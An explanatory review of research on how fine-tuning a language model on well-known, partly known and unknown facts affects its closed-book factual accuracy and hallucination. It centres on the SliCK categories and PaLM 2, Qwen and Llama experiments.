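# How fine-tuning on well-known, partly known and unknown facts changes a language model's factual accuracy

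## What it means for a model to know a fact partly

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In the first phase of training, called pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to improve its predictions across a very large body of text, and the network learns many facts in the process. Developers then usually train the resulting base model on a much smaller set of examples, each of which pairs a prompt with a target answer. This second phase is called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT.

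Fine-tuning a model on questions and answers changes how accurately it answers other questions, and the size of the change depends on how well the base model already knew the facts in the examples. In several experiments, training on facts that the model got right only some of the time led to higher accuracy than training on facts it always or never got right. Those experiments need a precise definition of "only some of the time".

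### Facts, questions and held-out tests

A base model is trained to continue text, so it doesn't reliably answer questions. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, points out that it may follow a question with an answer, more questions, or a remark that the question is important, since all of these follow questions in ordinary writing. Supervised fine-tuning still trains the model to predict the next token, but on text in which an answer follows every question.

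Researchers in this field usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and answer. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) gives the example (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). The same fact can be written as a sentence, "The capital of the USA is Washington D.C.", or as a question with its answer. Pretraining text mostly states facts in sentences, but users mostly want answers to questions. In closed-book question answering, a model must answer from its parameters alone, without documents or search.

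Several of these studies use EntityQuestions, a dataset that Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) built in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* to test systems that search for relevant passages. They took 24 relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and turned each subject-relation-object triple into a question with a fixed template such as "Where was [E] born?". They drew the triples from a collection that matches each one to a sentence in Wikipedia. Most of these facts therefore probably appeared at least once in the pretraining data of any model trained on web text, and a fact labelled "Unknown" may be one of them.

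In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes of a Google model, on EntityQuestions. They trained on 12 relations, kept 7 for a separate test and dropped the other 5 because they were too similar to the training relations. They also deleted about 2% of the training questions that overlapped with the test set. For example, the name Bruce Smith appears in one question about occupation (poet) and another about birthplace (Faribault), and a model might use what it learned from one to answer the other.

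Training on one person's birthplace can teach a model at most that birthplace, because the example contains no information about where anyone else was born. So if accuracy rises on held-out questions, which concern facts absent from the fine-tuning data, the facts behind the extra right answers were already in the model's parameters, and fine-tuning made them easier to produce.

A model can sometimes answer correctly by guessing. Ghosal and colleagues describe a shortcut in which a model asked for someone's occupation ignores the name and gives a typical occupation, such as actor. Fine-tuning could in principle raise a held-out score by teaching the model which answers are common for each relation, and a careful experiment has to distinguish this from recall.

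Exposing knowledge means making a stored fact easier to produce, while adding knowledge means storing a new one. Held-out accuracy can help show whether fine-tuning exposed knowledge. To find out whether it added knowledge, researchers have to test the model on the training facts themselves and check whether it can use them outside the exact wording it trained on.

### Counting right answers

Gekhman and colleagues count a model as knowing the answer to a question if it generates that answer when prompted. But a base model can give different answers to the same question on different occasions, for two reasons.

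The first is the prompt, in which the researchers put four solved questions about the same relation before the target question so that a base model will answer at all. For example, a prompt about occupations lists the jobs of Nicolas Roeg (film director), Crystal Geoffré (actor), Maurice Blondel (philosopher) and Javier de Burgos (politician), followed by a question about what kind of work Ron Konopka does. The right answer is "geneticist". The model might have answered differently if the examples had used four other people.

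The second is decoding, the step that turns probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. A setting called temperature (T) controls how strongly sampling favours the likely tokens, and T = 0 corresponds to greedy decoding.

P_Correct(q, a; M, T) is the chance that model M, at temperature T, gives the right answer a to question q, averaged over random four-example prompts. Gekhman and colleagues estimate it with 10 such prompts per question. For each prompt, they take one greedy answer and sample 16 more at T = 0.5, drawing each token from the 40 most probable. They calculate the share of correct answers separately for the 10 greedy answers and the 160 sampled ones.

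From the two shares the researchers derive four categories, a scheme they call SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). The examples are their own.

| Category | Greedy answers (10) | Sampled answers (160) | Question and right answer | What the model produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Any number correct | Who founded Science of Mind? Ernest Holmes | Ernest Holmes every time under greedy decoding |
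| MaybeKnown | Some correct, but not all | Any number correct | What is the capital of Toledo District? Punta Gorda | Greedy: sometimes Belmopan, sometimes Punta Gorda |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? Journalist | Greedy: film director, actor. Sampled: musician, journalist |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | Where is Benedict located? Hubbard County | Greedy: Louisiana, New Mexico. Sampled: Washington, Texas |

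The Toledo District error is a near miss: the district lies in Belize, and Belmopan is the capital of Belize.

Suppose a model is asked for the birthplace of Marta Ilves, an invented sculptor born in Tartu. Its greedy answer is Tartu under three of the ten prompts and Tallinn under the other seven, so the greedy share is 3/10, or 0.3. When answers are sampled, the same three prompts give Tartu 30 times out of 48 and the other seven give it 12 times out of 112, so the sampled share is 42/160, or about 0.26. The fact is MaybeKnown because the greedy share is strictly between 0 and 1.

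If all ten greedy answers were Tallinn instead, the fact would drop to WeaklyKnown, even with the same 42 correct samples. A single Tartu among the 160 samples would be enough to keep it there, and with none it would be Unknown. If all ten greedy answers were Tartu, the fact would be HighlyKnown, however scattered the samples were. The samples therefore matter only for separating WeaklyKnown from Unknown, and MaybeKnown covers everything from one correct greedy answer in ten to nine in ten. "Partly known" is a looser term for any fact a model answers correctly only some of the time, and MaybeKnown is one exact version of it.

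Gekhman and colleagues report that 24% of all questions in EntityQuestions are HighlyKnown, 23% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 36% Unknown. (Their counts for the 81,700 training questions on the 12 chosen relations give 24, 25, 17 and 34%.) These shares vary widely between relations. For example, 71% of questions about the country in which a work or product originated are HighlyKnown, compared with under 5% of questions about birthplaces, more than half of which are Unknown.

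Part of that contrast may come from lucky guesses rather than knowledge. A model that names the United States whenever it is unsure will score ten out of ten on every American film, and the procedure will classify those films as HighlyKnown. There are far more birthplaces than countries, so a default guess about birthplace would be right much less often.

### How far to trust the categories

An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly, so "Minnesota", the state that contains Hubbard County, would be marked wrong for Benedict. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that had failed the match and found that 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases of the right answer, and four were right but broader or narrower than the reference. Such grading errors put some facts in a lower category than they belong in. They affect HighlyKnown most, because a fact loses that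 label if even one of its ten answers is a paraphrase.

A fact is classed as "unknown" if the model never produced the right answer in 170 tries, but the model's parameters can still hold some trace of it. If the model has a 1% chance of producing the right answer on each sample, 160 independent samples will all miss it about one time in five. If the chance is 0.1%, they will all miss it 85% of the time.

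The sampling settings make rare answers even rarer. A temperature of 0.5 squares each token's probability and rescales the results, so a token that was 12 times less likely than the most likely one becomes 144 times less likely. Sampling also cannot detect the kind of knowledge found in work cited by Ghosal and colleagues, where probes of a model's internal activations recovered correct facts although the model's output was wrong.

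Gekhman and colleagues checked whether the facts they labelled Unknown were missing from the base model. If a fact is missing, a model fine-tuned on other facts should still fail the question. They trained on five different sets of examples and tested each resulting model at two stopping points. Accuracy on the Unknown test questions never rose above 3.2%, and some of those correct answers were presumably lucky guesses.

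This is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning will not enable the model to recall the facts in this category. It is weaker evidence that the model lacks these facts, because a fact stored too weakly for supervised fine-tuning to retrieve would give the same low score.

Gekhman and colleagues also compared SliCK with a method that asks the model to judge an answer instead of producing one. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed models a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true. P(True) is the probability that the model puts on "True". Kadavath and colleagues used it to have models assess their own answers. Gekhman and colleagues always proposed the correct answer and treated a low P(True) as a sign that the model did not know the fact.

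SliCK was compared with P(True) at every possible P(True) cut-off. When both methods labelled the same share of test questions as Unknown, the fine-tuned model correctly answered many more of the questions in P(True)'s Unknown group, so P(True) had mislabelled more answerable questions. Using fewer than ten prompts made SliCK worse in the same way, which suggests that varied prompts help it classify facts accurately.

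The researchers call this comparison preliminary, and it covers one model. The test also slightly favours SliCK, because it scores each method by what the model later produces, and SliCK itself measures what a model produces.

### Popularity as a second measure

Labeling the full dataset with SliCK took Gekhman and colleagues more than 15 million model runs, and the labels hold only for the model that produced them. Other researchers use the popularity of the subject, a less direct measure that takes less computation. They reason that people and places that attract a lot of attention also appear often in pretraining text, and that a model learns best what appears there often.

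In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) introduced PopQA, a dataset of about 14,000 questions over 16 Wikidata relations. It records the popularity of each question's subject as monthly Wikipedia page views. The subjects range widely in popularity and include many long-tail entities, the numerous people, places and works that text rarely mentions. The researchers tested ten models without any fine-tuning. Even the strongest, a version of GPT-3, correctly answered only 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects.

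*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) provides stronger evidence for the link between exposure and knowledge. The researchers counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model, rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of such documents went from 10 to 10,000. To test whether exposure caused the higher accuracy, they trained a smaller model twice, once on a full corpus and once after deleting the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had many documents deleted.

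Page views are a much less direct measure of what a model saw in training than document counts are. In the PopQA tests, the correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was about 0.4 for the strongest GPT-3 model and about 0.1 for a small one. Popularity can therefore help predict what a model knows on average, but it is a weak predictor of whether the model will answer any single question correctly.

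A model may not know a fact about a popular subject because the fact itself is obscure. Millions of people may read about an actor without ever coming across the name of the actor's child. Kandpal and colleagues found that when the subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mention the subject alone no longer predicted accuracy.

Guessing can also make the two measures disagree, because a model can answer correctly about an obscure subject without knowing the fact. Mallen and colleagues found that accuracy on "country" questions was high and showed no trend with popularity, and they think the models were using clues in the names. For example, a model could guess that an obscure village with a Polish-sounding name is in Poland.

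SliCK also differs from page views because it sorts facts by how one particular model answers questions about them, while page views rank facts the same way for every model. The most popular half of a dataset will therefore have more well-known facts than the other half, but also many partly known and unknown ones. An experiment that fine-tunes on that half may get different results from one that sorts facts by SliCK category, even if both are right.

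### Earlier ideas about what fine-tuning does

Before anyone sorted training facts by how well the model knew them, researchers had proposed several accounts of how fine-tuning affects factual answers. These accounts make different predictions about two training sets that have true answers and identical question templates, and differ only in how well the base model knows the facts. None of them gives a reason to expect the best results from facts the model partly knows.

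The most modest explanation is that a model has learned its facts from running prose, and fine-tuning teaches it to retrieve them in answer to questions. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this explanation to Kazemi, Mittal and Ramachandran (2023), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models*, and to Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*. It implies that fine-tuning should cover the kinds of question users will ask. It also implies that the two training sets should work equally well, since both teach the same format.

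*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a model represents the reliable sources in its pretraining text as a cluster, a "truthful persona". Fine-tuning on true answers would then steer the model towards that persona on every topic.

Researchers trained Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, on true answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. On 164 unrelated test questions from the same set, truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, according to an automatic judge. Training on false answers lowered the figure to 10%. Training on equal amounts of ordinary trivia or web-search questions brought no improvement (24% and 38%), so practice at answering questions does not explain the gain.

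The result is striking but limited. On a second set of misconceptions, the rise was from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Joshi and colleagues also note that TruthfulQA has surface patterns a model could exploit, such as "no" often being the right answer. The theory concerns the choice between a truth and a widespread falsehood that both appear in the pretraining text, and there is no widespread falsehood about where a minor sculptor was born. According to the persona account, the training answers need to be true, but how familiar the model is with them should make no difference.

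John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought it mattered whether a model already knew the facts it was fine-tuned on. In a 2023 talk reported by the news site The Decoder, he described a model's knowledge as a graph of facts and fine-tuning as learning a function that operates on the graph. If the training data give "Sci-Fi" as the genre of Star Wars and the graph already contains that fact, the model learns to output what it knows. If the data give "Solo" as the title of the Han Solo spin-off and the graph lacks that fact, the model learns to make things up when it doesn't know the answer, even though "Solo" is correct.

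*Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (Gao, 2021) argues more generally that a system that imitates a better-informed demonstrator will copy the demonstrator's confidence and fill the gaps in its own information with guesses.

Goldberg's argument depends on what a model learns when it is trained on an answer it does not know. The model can memorise that one question and answer, which is harmless but doesn't help with other questions, or it can generalise and learn to invent plausible answers. Which of these happens is an empirical question, and readers challenged him on it in the comments. One pointed to results from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper in which supervised fine-tuning reduced hallucination relative to the base model. Another argued that training which updates all the weights may store the new fact along with the habit of answering, much as pretraining does.

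Schulman's conjecture predicts that the training set of known facts will produce a more accurate model than the set of unknown ones. But it only distinguishes facts inside the model's knowledge graph from facts outside it. If anything, it suggests that the safest training examples are the facts a model knows best.

The fourth account gives fine-tuning the smallest role. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses. Human judges found its replies as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons. This work led to the superficial alignment hypothesis, according to which a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and learns in fine-tuning which style or format to use with people. The paper describes the model as learning a style "to expose" what it already has.

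Their evidence consists of preferences over whole replies to 300 prompts, which do not measure how many facts a model recalls. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) also objects that "knowledge" and "capabilities" have no precise meaning in the hypothesis, and that its defenders rely on different kinds of support: some stress how few examples suffice, others how few parameters need to change, and others that a good prompt can do the job without any training. The paper offers a definition based on algorithmic information theory instead. For closed-book questions, though, the original wording is precise enough to test. If fine-tuning teaches only style, any set of true answers in the right style should work equally well, whichever facts it contains.

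## The PaLM 2 experiment that compared four degrees of knowledge

The finding that partly known facts make the best training data comes from 2024 experiments by Gekhman and colleagues. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a model now several generations old, on training sets that matched in size and format but differed in how well the base model already knew the facts.

### Five training sets of the same size

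The HighlyKnown and Unknown categories contain very different mixtures of relations, so the researchers couldn't use all the training questions in each category as a separate training set. Questions about countries and capitals make up 72% of the HighlyKnown questions but only 6% of the Unknown ones. A model trained on all the HighlyKnown questions would have been trained mostly on geography, and that alone could have changed its accuracy.

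To prevent this, they took the same number of questions from every category within each of the 12 relations, matching the size of the smallest category. For "Where was [E] born?" the smallest category is HighlyKnown, with 369 questions. For "Which country is [E] located in?" it is Unknown, with 364. The 12 minimums add up to 6,142 questions, which is the size of each single-category set, and countries and capitals make up 20% of each set.

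Four of the sets each contain questions from a single SliCK category. The fifth, the natural mix, is the same size but has the same proportion of each category as the whole dataset, so roughly 1,500 of its questions are MaybeKnown and a little over 2,000 are Unknown.

Training updated all of the model's weights and ran for 50 epochs, or passes through the training set. After each epoch the researchers measured accuracy on a separate development set. Early stopping means using the model from the epoch with the highest development accuracy, which came after 5 to 10 epochs. By epoch 50 the models answered all their training questions correctly, a point the researchers call convergence. Their conclusions also held with learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower.

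The researchers then tested each model on 10,481 held-out questions about the same 12 relations. Each test prompt contained a short instruction and a question, without the solved examples they had used to label the facts.

### Which training set worked best

The tables give the percentage of test questions that each model answered correctly, overall and for each category of test question. At early stopping, the results were:

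| Training set | All questions | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 98.7 | 60.1 | 9.0 | 0.6 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 98.4 | 69.9 | 12.1 | 1.0 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 95.0 | 59.2 | 8.6 | 0.4 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 95.6 | 52.9 | 6.5 | 0.6 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 98.0 | 67.6 | 14.1 | 1.8 |

At convergence, they were:

| Training set | All questions | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown |
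|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.0 | 98.4 | 58.8 | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.2 | 97.5 | 68.2 | 12.9 | 1.3 |
| WeaklyKnown | 35.4 | 73.5 | 55.8 | 17.2 | 2.2 |
| Unknown | 25.8 | 55.8 | 36.6 | 12.2 | 3.2 |
| Natural mix | 41.8 | 95.5 | 61.7 | 14.8 | 2.5 |

The Unknown set did worst, as Schulman's conjecture predicts. But the MaybeKnown set beat the HighlyKnown set, which contained the facts the model knew best, by 3.1 points at early stopping and 3.2 at convergence.

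Gekhman and colleagues tested the differences by splitting the test questions at random into 100 groups and comparing the models' accuracy in each group. MaybeKnown's lead over HighlyKnown is significant at the 1% level. These tests account for chance in the choice of test questions but not in training. Training on a different draw of 6,142 questions could change all of these numbers, and the tests do not measure by how much.

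### Where the 3.1 points come from

The calculation below uses the paper's figures to break down the MaybeKnown set's lead by category, which the paper itself does not do. For each category, it multiplies the difference in accuracy at early stopping by the category's share of the test questions.

| Test category | Number of questions | Share of test | MaybeKnown set minus HighlyKnown set | Contribution to the lead |
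|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 2,464 | 23.5% | −0.3 | −0.07 |
| MaybeKnown | 2,699 | 25.8% | +9.8 | +2.52 |
| WeaklyKnown | 1,856 | 17.7% | +3.1 | +0.55 |
| Unknown | 3,462 | 33.0% | +0.4 | +0.13 |
| All | 10,481 | 100% | +3.1 | +3.13 |

About four-fifths of the lead comes from MaybeKnown test questions. The model trained on MaybeKnown facts got about 265 more of these right, along with 58 more WeaklyKnown and 14 more Unknown questions, but about 7 fewer HighlyKnown ones. The overall lead of 3.1 points therefore depends on the mix of questions in the test. It would have been almost 10 points if the test had only MaybeKnown questions, and almost zero if it had only HighlyKnown and Unknown ones.

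Training on one kind of fact doesn't always give the best accuracy on that kind. At early stopping, the model trained on WeaklyKnown facts answered only 8.6% of WeaklyKnown test questions correctly, compared with 12.1% for the model trained on MaybeKnown facts and 14.1% for the one trained on the natural mix. The WeaklyKnown model had the best score on these questions only at convergence (17.2%), and by then its accuracy on HighlyKnown questions had fallen from 95.0% to 73.5%.

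The tables have no row for the base model, so it is also unclear whether MaybeKnown training helped or HighlyKnown training did harm. After HighlyKnown training, the model scored 60.1% on MaybeKnown questions. That could be a rise or a fall, because the MaybeKnown label covers a wide range of accuracy in the base model.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on four relations before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the model correctly answered about 64% of held-out MaybeKnown questions and 15–17% of WeaklyKnown questions. After training on HighlyKnown facts alone, its accuracy fell to about 60% and 4–5%, respectively. The researchers suggest that practice on easily retrieved facts makes harder-to-retrieve facts less accessible.

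If PaLM 2-S behaved the same way, some of the 3.1 points come from avoiding damage by training on MaybeKnown facts, and the rest come from improvement over the base model. The Qwen figures can't show how large each part is, because Kaplan and colleagues never trained on MaybeKnown facts.

The Qwen baselines also make the WeaklyKnown results for PaLM 2-S harder to interpret. PaLM 2-S scored 12.1% on these questions after fine-tuning, although the base model's greedy answers to them had all been wrong. Fine-tuning may have exposed knowledge the model already had, but a change of prompt may be enough to produce some of the correct answers, since Qwen got 15–17% of its WeaklyKnown questions right without any fine-tuning.

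Another possible explanation has less to do with retrieving facts. The training sets match in their relations but may differ in their answers. For "Which country was [E] created in?", for instance, the United States may be the answer to HighlyKnown questions more often than to MaybeKnown ones. Training on MaybeKnown questions might then improve the model's guesses by better teaching it which answers are likely. Accuracy for each relation would help to test this, but the tables combine all 12 relations.

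The model may also have learned the level of detail used in the dataset's answers, such as naming a county instead of a state, but this probably can't account for the whole gain. About a tenth of the failed answers that Gekhman and colleagues checked were paraphrases or differed from the reference only in level of detail. The model trained on HighlyKnown facts missed 39.9% of MaybeKnown questions. If a tenth of those misses were of this kind and MaybeKnown training had fixed them all, that would explain about 4 of the 9.8 points. This is a rough estimate, because the share could be higher for MaybeKnown questions.

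### Why the natural mix falls behind with longer training

At early stopping, the model trained on the natural mix scored 43.5%, statistically indistinguishable from the 43.6% of the model trained on the MaybeKnown set. Only about a quarter of the questions in the natural mix are MaybeKnown, but the model trained on it answered 67.6% of MaybeKnown test questions correctly. That is about three-quarters of the way from the HighlyKnown model's 60.1% to the MaybeKnown model's 69.9%.

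The two models had nearly equal totals because their differences largely cancelled out. Weighted as before, the model trained on the natural mix scored about 0.7 points lower than the other on HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown questions and about 0.6 points higher on WeaklyKnown and Unknown ones.

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that training data may only need to include some MaybeKnown facts. On this evidence, someone who stops training early has little reason to sort the facts and discard those that aren't MaybeKnown. However, the experiment doesn't prove that the natural mix worked because of its MaybeKnown questions, since the researchers did not train on a natural mix without them.

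Longer training opened a gap between the natural mix and the MaybeKnown set. By epoch 50, accuracy had fallen to 41.8% with the natural mix but was 43.2% with the MaybeKnown set, not significantly below that set's early-stopping score. The researchers traced this kind of decline to the Unknown questions by varying their share in another series of training sets, in which they grouped the other three categories as "Known".

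The model was much slower to fit the Unknown questions than the Known ones, that is, to produce the right answers to them during training. When its accuracy on the development set peaked, it had fitted most of the Known questions but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. After that, it fitted more of the Unknown questions, and its development accuracy fell.

The decline might have come from long training itself, so the researchers removed the Unknown questions and retrained on the rest. This made almost no difference at early stopping, perhaps because the model had hardly begun to fit those questions. At convergence, the models trained without Unknown questions were clearly more accurate, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown questions in the original set. Their accuracy barely fell between early stopping and convergence, even after 50 epochs, so long training did little harm by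 itself.

Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a linear regression, using the results after every epoch for all of these training sets:

Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (fitted Known questions ÷ all training questions) − 8.3 × (fitted Unknown questions ÷ all training questions)

According to this formula, a model that has fitted a training set of only Known questions should score 44.2%, and one that has fitted only Unknown questions should score 28.6%. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86).

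The formula is less reliable for individual models. The model trained only on Unknown questions actually scored 25.8% at convergence. For a set that is half Known and half Unknown, the formula gives 36.4% at convergence, but the model scored 38.8%. Errors of two or three points are small compared with the accuracy lost by training on Unknown questions, but nearly as large as MaybeKnown's lead over HighlyKnown.

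The regression cannot explain that lead because it gives all Known questions the same coefficient. It also doesn't show that WeaklyKnown questions, which count as Known, lowered accuracy when the model trained on them for long enough. When the training set contained only WeaklyKnown questions, accuracy fell from 39.2% to 35.4%.

In a further test, the researchers replaced the answer to every Unknown question in the half-and-half set with "I don't know". With the original answers, accuracy fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% at convergence. With the new answers, the model declined to answer many test questions, but it got 61.8% of the rest right at both stopping points. The decline therefore depends on training the model to give specific answers it didn't know, not on the unfamiliar questions themselves.

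With this remedy, the model answered only 58.7% of the test questions at early stopping, and the 61.8% accuracy covers only those. As a share of the whole test, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%, and wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### Learned guessing or interference between similar facts

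Fitting an unknown fact about one subject can lead to mistakes about another. Gekhman and colleagues favour the explanation that Schulman and others had proposed, that the model learns to give answers its own knowledge doesn't support. If so, it should also do this on other kinds of question. To test this, they gave the models 5,848 questions from the seven relations they had kept out of training, such as who wrote a book or founded a company.

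Fitting Unknown questions also lowered accuracy on relations that weren't in the fine-tuning data, by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the original relations. A regression on these results gave coefficients of +3.2 for fitted Known questions and −3.0 for fitted Unknown ones. Training a model on locations it didn't know could therefore make it worse at naming company founders. Either a general habit of guessing or general damage to stored facts would explain this well.

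Kaplan and colleagues designed an experiment to separate guessing from another possible cause, that learning a new fact disturbs stored facts about similar subjects. They taught Qwen 2.5-1.5B the countries of invented places. Some of the places' names combined pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random codes. The researchers assigned countries at random, so in both cases the model had to learn answers that its existing knowledge didn't support.

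The model learned all the new facts in both conditions, up to a million of them. Its accuracy on real places it had known well fell by almost 40 points from its peak with a million realistic names, but by only about 4 with a million codes. If the harm came from learning to guess, both kinds of name should have done similar damage.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested names that were partly realistic and partly code, using 10,000 facts of each type. Accuracy fell more when the base model's internal representations of the names were closer to those of real cities. The drop ranged from 2.1 points for pure codes to 10.3 points for fully realistic names. They conclude that interference between similar subjects is a main cause of the forgetting.

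This is strong evidence that training on unsupported answers doesn't immediately make a model guess about everything. But random codes are easy to tell apart from place names, so a model could still learn to guess when it sees codes and answer normally about Milan. The results for partly realistic names also fit this possibility, since a guessing habit might spread further to questions that look more alike.

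The two explanations also differ on the seven new relations. Interference depends on similarity between subjects, so it less obviously explains why new facts about places would disturb facts about books and companies. But the damage to these relations was less than half as large, which is consistent with interference weakening as subjects become less similar. Both causes may have contributed to the PaLM 2 results.

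### Whether fine-tuning teaches more than style

Gekhman and colleagues argue that fine-tuning teaches more than style, contrary to what the superficial alignment hypothesis of Zhou and colleagues implies. If it taught only style, they reason, all five training sets should have produced equally accurate models, but accuracy differed. The main evidence they cite is the HighlyKnown set, which was six times the size of the LIMA dataset and had a simpler format, but still left the model worse at using its existing knowledge than the MaybeKnown set did.

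The model had probably finished learning the format, so the hypothesis can't easily be defended by saying that it hadn't. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 models on mathematics and on questions that take several steps to answer. Most of the improvement in formatting came within the first 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as they added more. A short factual answer is a simpler format than a worked solution, and every PaLM 2 training set had more than 6,000 examples.

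The size of the effect supports the hypothesis more. Even the model trained only on Unknown facts scored 37.5% at early stopping, which is 86% of the best score, and it answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown questions correctly. So most of the models' accuracy at early stopping did not depend on which facts they were trained on. The choice of training facts mainly affected questions whose answers the models knew less securely.

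The definition of "superficial" matters too. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* measures how much information someone must add to a pretrained model to reach a given level of performance. It defines this amount as the length of the shortest program that reaches that level, including any training data in the program. For some tasks in mathematics, translation and instruction following, a program of about 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance.

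A set of 6,142 short questions and answers takes up a few hundred kilobytes at most. By this measure, fine-tuning on the MaybeKnown set is also a small adaptation, so the PaLM 2 results don't rule out the hypothesis. They do count against its original wording, because models fine-tuned on sets with the same format differed in accuracy.

### How much knowledge fine-tuning added

Gekhman and colleagues also conclude that models mostly learn to use existing knowledge in fine-tuning and struggle to take in new facts. They use "struggle" to mean only that the model learns these facts slowly, and it did eventually learn the answer to every Unknown training question. Their evidence therefore supports the claim that fine-tuning adds little knowledge when it is stopped early, but not the stronger claim that it can't add knowledge. They didn't report whether the model could use the new facts when a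 question was worded differently.

Experiments on Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been fine-tuned, support the narrower claim. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) trained it to match 800 medical terms with their identifier codes (ataxia, for example, is HP:0001251). The model could give 2.8% of the codes before training and had learned 71.9% after 20 epochs. To check for latent knowledge, the researchers sampled 50 answers for each term before training. The model learned a code after 2.9 epochs on average if at least one of those answers was right, and after 11.4 if none was. It still learned about 70% of the codes for which no sampled answer was right.

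In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) tested how many unknown facts they could add to the same model. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The model learned 500 unknown facts perfectly and about 98% of 3,000. It could also give the answers when the prompt included four solved questions, which the training prompts did not, so it had learned more than a response to one exact prompt. But in almost every version of the experiment, more facts moved to a lower knowledge category than to a higher one. Fine-tuning can therefore add facts, but it does so slowly and tends to damage the model's knowledge of others.

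Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Gradual Learning* that training on MaybeKnown facts exposes knowledge a model already has. They trained two models only on MaybeKnown facts, then sorted the facts left out of training into categories again. In Qwen2-7B, 31% of WeaklyKnown facts, which already had some trace in the model, had moved up to MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown, compared with only 3% of Unknown facts. In LLaMA3-8B, the figures were 43% and 8%.

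Li and colleagues suggest that the models inferred some of these facts from others. Exposure is a simpler explanation, since it is hard to infer a person's birthplace from facts about other people. Some facts also change category by chance when researchers sample the answers again. The researchers measured this by sorting the facts twice before fine-tuning the model, and they attribute a significant part of the changes to fine-tuning.

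### Limits of the PaLM 2 results

All the results in the two tables come from one model. Gekhman and colleagues explain that labelling the facts and training for 50 epochs took too much compute to repeat on several models. Later papers, including *From Parameters to Prompts* (2025) and *Stick to What You Know* (2026), have confirmed on newer models that unknown facts make worse training data than known ones. The comparison between MaybeKnown and HighlyKnown facts needs to be repeated separately.

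Every question also had one short answer, and the training data contained no other tasks. A biography or an explanation is harder to grade, and it can combine well-known, partly known and unknown facts, so it doesn't fit a single category. The researchers say that removing unknown facts from that kind of training data would require a new way to compare the model's answers with the reference answers.

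On the seven new relations, the researchers tested only models trained on mixtures of Known and Unknown questions. Their results therefore don't show whether a model trained on partly known birthplaces would be better at naming who wrote a book than one trained on well-known birthplaces.

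## The Llama experiments with five levels of mastery

In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison between partly known and well-known training facts to other models and new kinds of question. They fine-tuned five base models from Meta, all now several generations old: Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Llama-3 with 8 and 70 billion. They sorted facts into five levels of mastery, a finer division than SliCK's.

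### How the levels work

The facts again come from EntityQuestions, but the base model completes sentences instead of answering questions. For each topic, the researchers wrote 21 sentence openings, such as "[E] was born in", where [E] stands for the entity's name. For each fact, they sampled 10 completions of each opening at a temperature of 0.7. A completion counts as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in its first 32 tokens. The share of correct completions determines the fact's mastery level.

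| Mastery level | Share of completions correct | Number correct out of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 |
| 1 | Up to 25% | 1–52 |
| 2 | Over 25%, up to 50% | 53–105 |
| 3 | Over 50%, up to 75% | 106–157 |
| 4 | Over 75% | 158–210 |

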